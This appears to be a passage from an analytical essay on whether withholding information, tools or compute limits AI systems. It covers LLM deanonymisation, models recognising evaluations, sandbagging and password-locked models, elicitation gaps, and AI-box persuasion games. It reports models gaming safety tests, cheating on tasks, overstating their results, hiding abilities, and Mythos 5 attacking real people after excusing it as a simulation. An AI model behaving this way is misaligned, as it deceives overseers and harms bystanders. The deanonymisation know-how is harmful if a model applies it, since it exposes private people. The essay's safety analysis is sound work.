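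Such problems are suitable because their statements fix the answers. The model doesn't need to know the state of the world, and a careful check will expose a wrong answer. Two other results from 2026 are examples. In *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”*, the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in three pages. The conjecture, about half a century old, states that if no single broken link can split a network in two, one can always choose a set of loops in it that together use every link exactly twice. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped a mathematician refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map made of polynomials can be undone by another map of the same kind. The refutation is a short counterexample that anyone with patience can check by algebra.

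The HAWK result is similar, although it concerns security. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The scheme had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, which nobody had deployed, the next day.

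A signature scheme publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. The public key generally contains enough information to determine the private one, which stays secret only because the calculation would take too long. Developers who confine a capable system should therefore want secrets that no calculation can recover, such as a random password, or at least secrets protected by calculations that will stay out of reach as models improve.

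Although physics is an empirical science, physics exams belong with mathematics here because the questions supply the quantities and rely on known laws, so the student only has to calculate. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained a real physics error by the model. The rest were marked wrong because of faults such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers. After the researchers repaired the questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%.

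The mathematical results prove less about substitution than they seem to. Having all the necessary information was not enough for OpenAI's model, which made no reported progress on more than nine-tenths of the problems it received. More importantly, nobody had withheld anything from the models, which had trained on centuries of mathematics. Zhang quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit study, who called an earlier AI refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions but also drew together ideas already in the literature. A direct test of substitution would remove a branch of mathematics from a strong model's training and ask the model to prove theorems that depend on it. The closest test so far is the vintage models' attempts at programming, but those models are too small to settle the question.

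### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran an experiment much closer to what a developer would want to know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes how it asked models to invent a method for training AI systems. Human researchers had recently found a good one, which two of the models had never seen. Those two could run experiments, and spent thousands of dollars on them. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the findings.

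This is the best evidence in this area that withholding an idea can make a difference to a strong model. The models knew nearly everything else about machine learning and could test their guesses, but they still didn't make up for one missing method. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the method, and they did better but didn't fully solve the task either. That comparison can't show how much the knowledge helped, because the newer models may also have been more capable in general.

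However, this evidence covers only one method and two models, and the figures measure success within a particular budget. Ten times the budget might have closed the gap, or it might only have produced more failed ideas. People invented the method, presumably by reading the same literature and running the same kind of experiments, so it could be found from the available information. Withholding it therefore only delays its discovery, and the length of the delay depends on how fast models improve at this kind of search.

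### Facts to derive and facts to observe

One possible explanation for all these results is that missing information hinders a model a little in formal work, such as mathematics, and a lot in empirical work, such as biology. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea more exact by using Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's distinction between facts that follow from rules and facts that are arbitrary. A model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but somebody has to observe or look up an arbitrary fact, such as the year in which *The Shining* came out.

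The explanation is right about the extremes. No model has derived an arbitrary fact from nothing, and the most impressive discoveries are in fields where everything follows from the rules. But the subject alone doesn't determine what a system can work out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight episodes in which physicists added a new concept to the Standard Model, the present theory of elementary particles. In four of them, no new measurement forced the change. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for example, because it would cancel certain unwanted processes in the theory, and experiments found it later. A system with the old measurements and enough skill could in principle have made the same proposal. The explanation also doesn't account for the model's failure to find Newton's law, which could be derived from the orbits it was given.

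Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that most scientific discoveries lie between the two kinds of fact. The known data make some untested statements more plausible than the rest, without settling which of them are true. A model that proposes such statements will get some wrong. If γ is the average chance that a proposal is true, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is

γ / (1 − γ).

With γ at one half, the model makes one error for each discovery. With γ at one tenth, it makes nine.

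Those errors matter more when they are harder to detect. A proof checker can reject nine bad proofs in minutes, but a chemist has to make nine useless compounds to rule them out, and in Epoch AI's test the models had to pay for training runs. This explains the pattern better than missing information alone does. Mathematics is a good field for AI partly because the problem contains the information needed to solve it, and partly because a model can be wrong most of the time and still succeed.

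Models sometimes guess empirical facts correctly. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the models' knowledge cut-off. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

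The reasoning behind this goes back to a wartime method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, many one-off facts in a training set indicate that many related facts lie outside it. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, more of its output will then be statements that were not in its training data. If 20% of the training facts are one-offs and at most half of the plausible new statements are true, at most about 10% of the model's output can be both new and true. The proof assumes that each document states a single fact, which isn't the case for real documents, so the figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

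For a developer, this makes the means of checking guesses as important as the facts. A model that has lost some piece of biology may still produce ten guesses, one of them right, but it can't tell which without a laboratory or a person willing to run the experiments. The need to check guesses offers much less protection in software, because a system with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it and test each idea on the copy with almost no effort. But the system can't learn from the copy which version a particular company runs, or who there has permission to change it.

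## What models infer about people, places and tests from fragments

No system can work out from general knowledge alone who wrote an anonymous comment, or whether a request comes from a customer or a tester. But other information provides evidence about such facts, and a system may be able to see it.

### Three harmless facts

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in data that contained no names. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* explains that she needed only his date of birth, sex and ZIP code, which were also in a voter list.

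Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives the arithmetic for one voter list. With two sexes, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birthdays, there were

2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000

possible combinations, but only 54,805 voters. If every combination had been equally likely, about 86% of the voters would have shared theirs with nobody, since (1 − 1/365,000)⁵⁴⁸⁰⁴ ≈ 0.86. Real voters cluster in some age groups, which makes the true figure somewhat lower.

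Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* found that 87% of people in the US, or 216 million of 248 million, were probably unique. The share falls to 53% if the data give a town instead of a ZIP code, and to 18% if they give only a county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%.

Naming the person behind a unique combination of facts takes a second source that lists the same facts with names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test on volunteers who had shared their DNA data. About 579 of them had given all three facts, and Sweeney named 241, or 42%. Counting nicknames, 97% of those names were correct. The voter rolls and other public records she used presumably didn't cover everyone.

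The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, replied that her work is important but isn't a reason to reject de-identification as such. The voter list supports that reply. If medical data gave only the year of birth, there would be 1,000 combinations instead of 365,000, and each would fit about 55 voters. Removing the day and month of Weld's birth would therefore have protected him better than deleting his name did.

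### The mosaic argument

Intelligence agencies call the same idea the mosaic theory. Items that are useless separately can reveal something important when combined. According to Just Security, the US government has invoked the theory more often since the September 2001 attacks to refuse public requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes the Supreme Court's version, that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broader view.

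Few people dispute the mosaic theory as a description, but Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that officials usually use it to argue for secrecy, and that use is disputed. David E. Pozen, in a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal, called the theory essentially valid but objected that the government applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An official can always say that some unknown adversary holds the other information needed to infer a secret, and can't demonstrate the inference without revealing the secret. A hundred documents also contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so almost any document could reveal something when combined with others.

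Judges have also used the same reasoning against the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted a mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, reasoning that long surveillance can reveal more than its moments do when viewed separately.

A developer who decides what an AI system may see faces the same problem as the official but, unlike judges, can test the system with and without a particular item. However, a stronger system might find a use for an item that makes no difference to the tested one.

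### From attributes to names

Sweeney worked with structured data, but language models can draw similar inferences from ordinary writing. If someone complains that a football derby held up her tram, for example, a model can rule out most of the cities she might live in. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive study of such inferences in *Beyond Memorization*, and found that neither anonymising the text nor training the models to behave well protected people effectively.

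In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report that the models in the 2023 study inferred location, occupation and income with high accuracy, and that a later system called AutoProfiler inferred 85–92% of attributes correctly. In their own experiments, they tested whether models could identify a particular person from attributes.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the accounts and gave what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and declined to guess in 86 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers estimate, without a timed comparison, that a dedicated human investigator might need hours for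 the same work. On two smaller sets of accounts from the forum Reddit, the agent identified 25–52% of the people, and 72–90% of its guesses were right.

Those accounts were anonymous only because the researchers had edited them. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent searched for 33 of the scientists and named 11. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of these names because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. They judged the other nine correct, though nobody could confirm them for certain.

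In a larger experiment, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A system that guesses freely finds more people but makes more mistakes, so they measured how many people each method found when 90% or 99% of its guesses had to be correct.

| Method | Found, with 90% of guesses correct | Found, with 99% of guesses correct |
|---|---|---|
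| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Automatic text comparison only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With a model's brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With a model's longer reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Every row covers the same accounts. The older method could use only 332 listed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, so it failed partly because it ignored most of what people had written. The last two rows differ only in how long the model reasoned. Longer reasoning made no real difference at the looser standard but raised the share found from 36% to 45% at the stricter one. A decision about what is safe to reveal can therefore become outdated even if no one reveals anything more.

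### Style and place

The experiments on accounts relied mainly on what people wrote about, and less on how they wrote. Researchers in authorship attribution instead look for habits such as the frequency of small words or the structure of sentences, and try to discount subject matter, because different people can write about the same subject. According to Lermen and colleagues, the standard shared tests of whether two texts have the same author draw on about 100 authors, compared with 10,000 users in their largest Reddit experiment. They leave combining the two approaches for future work. If the combination succeeds, deleting every biographical detail from a text may not keep its author anonymous, because the author's writing habits would remain.

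Places identify people much as birthdays do. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study of mobile phone records in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Many people pass the same station at eight in the morning, but very few of them are also near the same office at noon, the same gym at six and the same house at midnight.

Removing details sometimes works. Lermen and colleagues describe a study in which models could often identify people from Wikipedia text, but even the best struggled with anonymised court decisions. In other work, medical records and chatbot conversations still contained enough context to infer sensitive attributes after commercial software had removed names and similar details. The results may differ because some kinds of redaction remove more context, or because more has been published elsewhere about some of the people.

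### How far the results carry over

The people in these experiments were easier to identify than most. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile isn't trying to stay anonymous and probably writes more freely than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for this reason.

How much a person has written also makes a large difference. In one experiment, researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, containing only their opinions about films, and tested whether a model could match the two. When 90% of the matches it proposed were correct, the model matched 8.5% of users overall. It matched 3.1% of those whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

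Success falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. On Hacker News, with 90% of guesses correct, the share of users identified was 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% among a million, which is plausible but well outside the range they tested.

A harder problem is that in real life the person may have no account among the candidates at all. Let π be the share of people who do have one, T the chance of finding it, W the chance of choosing a wrong account instead, and F the chance of naming an account for someone who has none. The share of guesses that are correct is then

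πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a system tries to find people's accounts. It names the right account for 50% of people who have one and a wrong account for 1% of them. It also names an account for 1% of people who have none. If everyone has an account, 98% of its guesses are correct. If only one person in 100 has one, this falls to 33%, or two wrong guesses for each right one.

Lermen and colleagues answer that a cautious system still works when only one person in 10,000 has a match, finding 9% of the matches with 90% of its guesses correct. That would require it to make no more than about one false match per million people without an account. The experiment included 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the system had made no false matches among them, the true rate could be one in 2,000, and then fewer than 2% of its guesses would be right. The researchers acknowledge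 that the results vary a lot when matches are this rare.

A correct name does harm only when somebody uses it, and a stalker who already knows a victim's address gains little from finding her forum account. Lermen and colleagues also think that models use the same signals as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper. But the expense of finding ordinary people was most of their protection, and at $4 each, 10,000 attempts cost $40,000. Wrong answers can also do harm. Each of the 25 mistaken identifications on Hacker News attributed somebody's posts to a different person.

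### Hiding a test from a model

Developers also usually don't tell a model when it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in real use if it knows. The model still sees the task, the files and the people in the scenario, any of which may look artificial.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test transcript and one real transcript at random, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness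 of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Some of the clues were misleading. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, although it has nothing to do with whether the conversation is real. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this in their scores.

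### Suspicion and detection

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

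All the cases behind the 96% were tests, so a model that always suspects a test would have scored 100%. The figure is therefore not a detection rate. To detect tests, a model must also suspect them less often when the task is real.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and that one session in 1,000 is a test. In a million sessions, it would correctly suspect 960 tests and wrongly suspect 99,900 real tasks, so about 1% of its suspicions would be right. In a laboratory where nearly every session is a test, the same model's suspicions would nearly always be right, even though it is no better at telling tests from real tasks. If it also suspected 96% of real tasks, its suspicions would give no evidence of whether a session was a test.

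A model that wrongly suspects its targets are simulated can be dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. When the situation was recreated in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The model may therefore have used the claim of simulation partly as an excuse.

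cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

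### Which fact the tester needs to hide

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks that included warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made good decisions less often in tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better in tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large one. Stating the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from stating an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

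In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment on newer models, which added one line to a task that tempted them to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the line revealed what the test was for as well as that it was a test, Fable 5.2's result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding quite well, despite seeming at first to contradict it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

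*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that models can have either without the other. Hiding what a test measures therefore seems to matter more than hiding the word "test", but the scenario usually reveals what is being measured. For example, a model that finds a folder of unguarded passwords during a bookkeeping task may infer that the test measures whether it will use them.

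### What a limit on inputs has to remove

Deleting an explicit fact from what a system can observe is easier than removing the clues to it. If a developer hides a user's name from an email assistant but lets it read her messages and calendar, the assistant can still work out who she is. The clues are spread over many items, much as hints to a fact can be scattered through training text, and each item has some legitimate use.

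Giving a model fewer or less precise details makes it harder for the model to infer the rest. Replacing a date of birth with a year multiplies the number of people who fit by about 365, and people with one film in common were about fifteen times harder to match than people with ten or more. These limits make a correct inference less likely but still possible. They also make an assistant less useful. For example, it can't remind someone to attend a meeting if it knows only the month.

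Removing the evidence that a model is being tested requires making test inputs the same as real ones. If a tester replayed a real request in an exact copy of the real environment, no model, however capable, could tell the two apart, because its input would be identical in both. Testers can get close to this for a question about tax law, but not easily for an agent that might send money or attack a computer. They have to replace the bank or the victim with a fake, which gives the model evidence that it is in a test.

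## The same system measured with and without tools

The most direct way to measure the effect of withholding a tool is to test the same model with and without it. Developers often publish only one of the two scores. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's newest model scored 74.2% with tools on a hard general exam, but it gives no score without them. In the published pairs, the effect of a tool varies a great deal with the task and the model.

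### Search and code

The exam is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. Three models have scores both with and without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the test's set-up and results, covers Claude Mythos Preview. Hacker News' *System Card*, a reader's list of figures from June 2026, covers its successor, Mythos 5. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's own figures for a Chinese model.

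| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

For Mythos Preview, the tools were web search, code execution and automatic summaries of its earlier work. DeepSeek's model was 16 points behind Mythos 5 when neither had tools and less than five points behind when both did. On this exam, taking tools away from Mythos 5 lowered its score to slightly below that of DeepSeek's model with tools.

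The weaker model may have gained more because search gave it facts that the stronger models had already learned. If so, withholding search will achieve less as models learn more in training. But three models are too few to establish this. The companies also ran their tests separately, and DeepSeek doesn't describe the tools its model used.

A model with search can also score higher by finding the exam's answers online. Anthropic therefore blocks websites that discuss the exam, and has another model read every transcript and mark down any answer that came from such a site. Its blocklist for Mythos 5.1 has more than 70 entries, including web archives and copies of other sites. The blocklist is itself an access restriction, and its length suggests how hard it is to keep one published set of questions from a system that can search.

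Some tools change what a test measures. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects to xAI reporting scores with a Python tool on two mathematics contests that students complete by hand. This is a fair complaint if the aim is to compare a model with the students. But if people will use the system with Python, the score with Python is the relevant one for judging what harm it could do.

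### More computing time

A model can also do better if it has longer to work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt and got credit if any was correct. In half of the runs, they also received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

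The models had no tools for 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but raising their budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million improved their scores by 8.3 points on average when nobody told them which answers were correct. The two Claude models in the table gained about as much from tools. The comparison is rough because a model that gets credit for the best of several answers has an advantage over a model that must choose one. Even so, it suggests that computing time can partly substitute for tools, so a developer who withholds tools but allows unlimited time may achieve less than expected.

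On this exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the system was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. Each reply from the grader carried at most one bit of information. This feedback helped much less on some other tests, including FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Gains from exceeding the usual budgets differed widely between subjects. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points, but McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so each problem was worth about eight points. Scores rose by 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which are both software tests, and by 0.3 points on HealthBench, where answers to medical questions are graded using doctors' criteria.

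The small gains in software are misleading. According to *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research by the UK institute AISI, going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. Testers already allow up to 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so most of the benefit comes before the point where McFadyen and colleagues started measuring. The medical result is more convincing, since every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. However, the models had no tools on HealthBench, so the result doesn't show whether a search engine would have helped. AISI thinks extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

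The largest effects were in computer security. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

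This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found this relationship in its own security tasks and in 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not make.

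A cap on computing time can therefore limit long projects, if the system can't save its work and continue later. In earlier work on security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes a little over four doublings. A limit that relies on the price of tokens will weaken as they get cheaper, unlike a cap the developer enforces.

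### Scaffolds and the elicitation gap

A scaffold is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can make a large difference by itself. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR showed in 2024 that on certain agent tasks, changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version. More recently, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents on BrowseComp, which tests how well a system finds obscure facts on the web, according to Hacker News. The team failed 44% less often with the same underlying model.

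Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, an opinion essay from June 2026, describes a company in Prague that reproduced some of Anthropic's security results with a much smaller model and a more sophisticated scaffold. The essay also argues that Anthropic's Fable model stood out mainly because it needed less scaffolding than earlier models. If both claims are right, withholding a good scaffold limits weak models more than strong ones, and anyone with programming skill can build a replacement. But the essay gives no measurements to show how large either effect is.

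Researchers had tried to put a size on such improvements before agents were common. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. Let C be the computation used to train a model, and C′ the computation needed to train an unimproved model that performs as well as the improved one. The "compute-equivalent gain" is then

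C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so learning to use tools improved the smaller model's results on those tests by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

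Letting a model look up similar passages while it predicts text gave a gain above 43 on one collection of text and smaller gains on others. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many tests. This required no further training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Most of the improvements gave a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

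These figures apply to particular tests. A calculator that makes a model 20 times better by this measure in arithmetic may add nothing in chemistry. The gains can't simply be multiplied, because two improvements may fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. But they didn't need precise figures for their main conclusion, that a model can become much more capable after its developer has tested it, at a cost many people can afford. They therefore suggested a "safety buffer", which means taking protective measures before a model's tested capability reaches the level considered dangerous.

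### Abilities hidden on purpose

Measuring an elicitation gap exactly requires knowing the best a model can do, which nobody knows for ordinary models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by creating the gap themselves. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then try to recover the hidden ability without the password and compare the results with the models' scores with the password.

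In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. This makes sense because a choice among four options carries at most two bits, while a full solution contains much more information about how to do the task. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

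Greenblatt and colleagues could not fully recover the locked model's abilities with examples from a weaker model, however many they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards a model for correct answers. This worked well for programming but badly in mathematics when the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning could fail in the same way on a model with superhuman abilities if the model showed no sign of them, and nobody could write good examples to use instead.

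In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested other ways to recover hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that fine-tuning worked, but adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity did not. They think the second method often fails because the lock works like a switch, so too small a change has no effect. Their own way of changing the internal activity recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in 11 locked models.

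*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment on detecting models that sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify them. Better prompts didn't reliably restore the sandbagging models' full performance. Training on a single correct example consistently did, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding something.

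The amount of training needed still helps distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. One example can restore a hidden ability, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had still not caught up after hundreds of millions of tokens of biology. If an ability returns after a handful of examples, the model almost certainly had most of it already. A developer who mistakes a hidden ability for a missing one will greatly overestimate the work needed to bring it out.

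Researchers planted the hidden abilities in all of these experiments, and real ones might be harder to find. The experiments also didn't cover tools. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold, so even a tester who recovers every hidden ability has to measure those gains separately.

### A test that misses the danger

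A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak elicitation and missing tools can combine. Suppose a harm takes five steps, and the system must get all of them right. Its developer has decided not to release any system that would succeed more than half the time. Testers give the system a plain prompt and no tools, and it gets each step right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

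0.6⁵ = 0.08, or 8%.

Better prompts raise its success on each step to 70%, and its overall chance to 17%. It still looks safe. A search engine and a code interpreter then raise its success on each step to 90%:

0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%.

The system is now over the threshold. The tools raised its chance of success at each step by less than a third, but over five steps that more than tripled its chance of finishing.

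A safety buffer might not have caught this. If the developer had decided to act at 25% instead of 50%, the system would still have passed both tests without tools. A test with tools but plain prompts might have given an 80% chance for each step and 33% overall, which is above the 25% threshold. In this example, leaving out the tools was a worse mistake than using plain prompts.

The 17% figure is still correct for a system with good prompts and no tools. If the developer can permanently keep the tools away from the system, the restriction lowers the chance of harm from 59% to 17%.

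### The argument from inability

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it is unable to cause a given harm. This is a stronger claim than saying that it is unlikely to try. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Causing the harm requires the ability to do certain tasks.
2. The system failed those tasks in tests.
3. The testers drew out its abilities at least as well as anyone will after release.
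4. In use, the system will not have, and cannot obtain, any tools, information or computing time that it lacked in the tests.
5. Nobody will retrain the system in a way that gives it the missing abilities.

If all five are true, the system can't cause the harm, whatever its aims are. The argument is attractive because nobody has to establish what those aims are.

The failed tests are usually the easiest part to document, and it is much harder to show that the testers drew out everything the system could do. Greenblatt and colleagues observe that there may always be an undiscovered prompt that produces a better result. They also distinguish prompts that bring out an ability from prompts that supply it. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator brings out its existing ability in French, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt may add knowledge it lacked.

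The premise about tools and information covers cases like the dictionary, and it is the part of the argument that involves access restrictions. If the tests excluded search but the finished product includes it, or if the system can obtain a search tool after release, the argument fails even if every test result is accurate. When a developer relies on a sandbox to keep tools away, the argument therefore depends on the sandbox working, which the tests don't measure.

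Tools can also undermine the choice of tasks. Testers might assume that a harm requires fluent French and find that the system can't speak it, but with a translation program the system wouldn't need to. Testers therefore have to consider any tools the system might have when they list the necessary tasks, or they may miss a route that a tool makes possible.

The safest approach is to test the system with more tools and computing time than it will have in use. If it still fails, the argument can hold even if the sandbox leaks or the product gains a new feature. But a capable system may succeed at the harder test, and the developer then needs a different argument. When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot realistically guarantee the premises about tools and retraining. The developer would have to show that the system remains incapable with any tools and training that a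 determined user could supply.

### A system with only text and a reader

A chatbot with no tools can still affect the world in one way, by influencing the person who reads its answers. The best-known attempts to test this are the "AI box" games. One person plays an AI system confined to a computer, and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text, and the AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to let it out.

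Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Yudkowsky played five of these games and Justin Corwin played 26. Each persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in many games, but not all. Yudkowsky's opponents approached him and had to listen for at least two hours. Corwin chose his own opponents and set no time limit.

The games show that some people will change their minds in such a conversation after agreeing to play someone who shouldn't. They show little else, partly because five games are too few to estimate a success rate. Even five wins out of five would be compatible with a true rate of 55%, since a player that good would win five in a row about 5% of the time. The players were also not a random sample of people, and letting out an imaginary AI has no real consequences. Yudkowsky has not published the transcripts, so nobody else can examine what persuaded his opponents.

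The games are also weak evidence that confinement works. A gatekeeper who resisted a talented human player has not shown that he could resist a current AI model, which might be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Using only text, the AI was more persuasive on social and political issues.

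### The persuasion trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on how text alone affects political opinions. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

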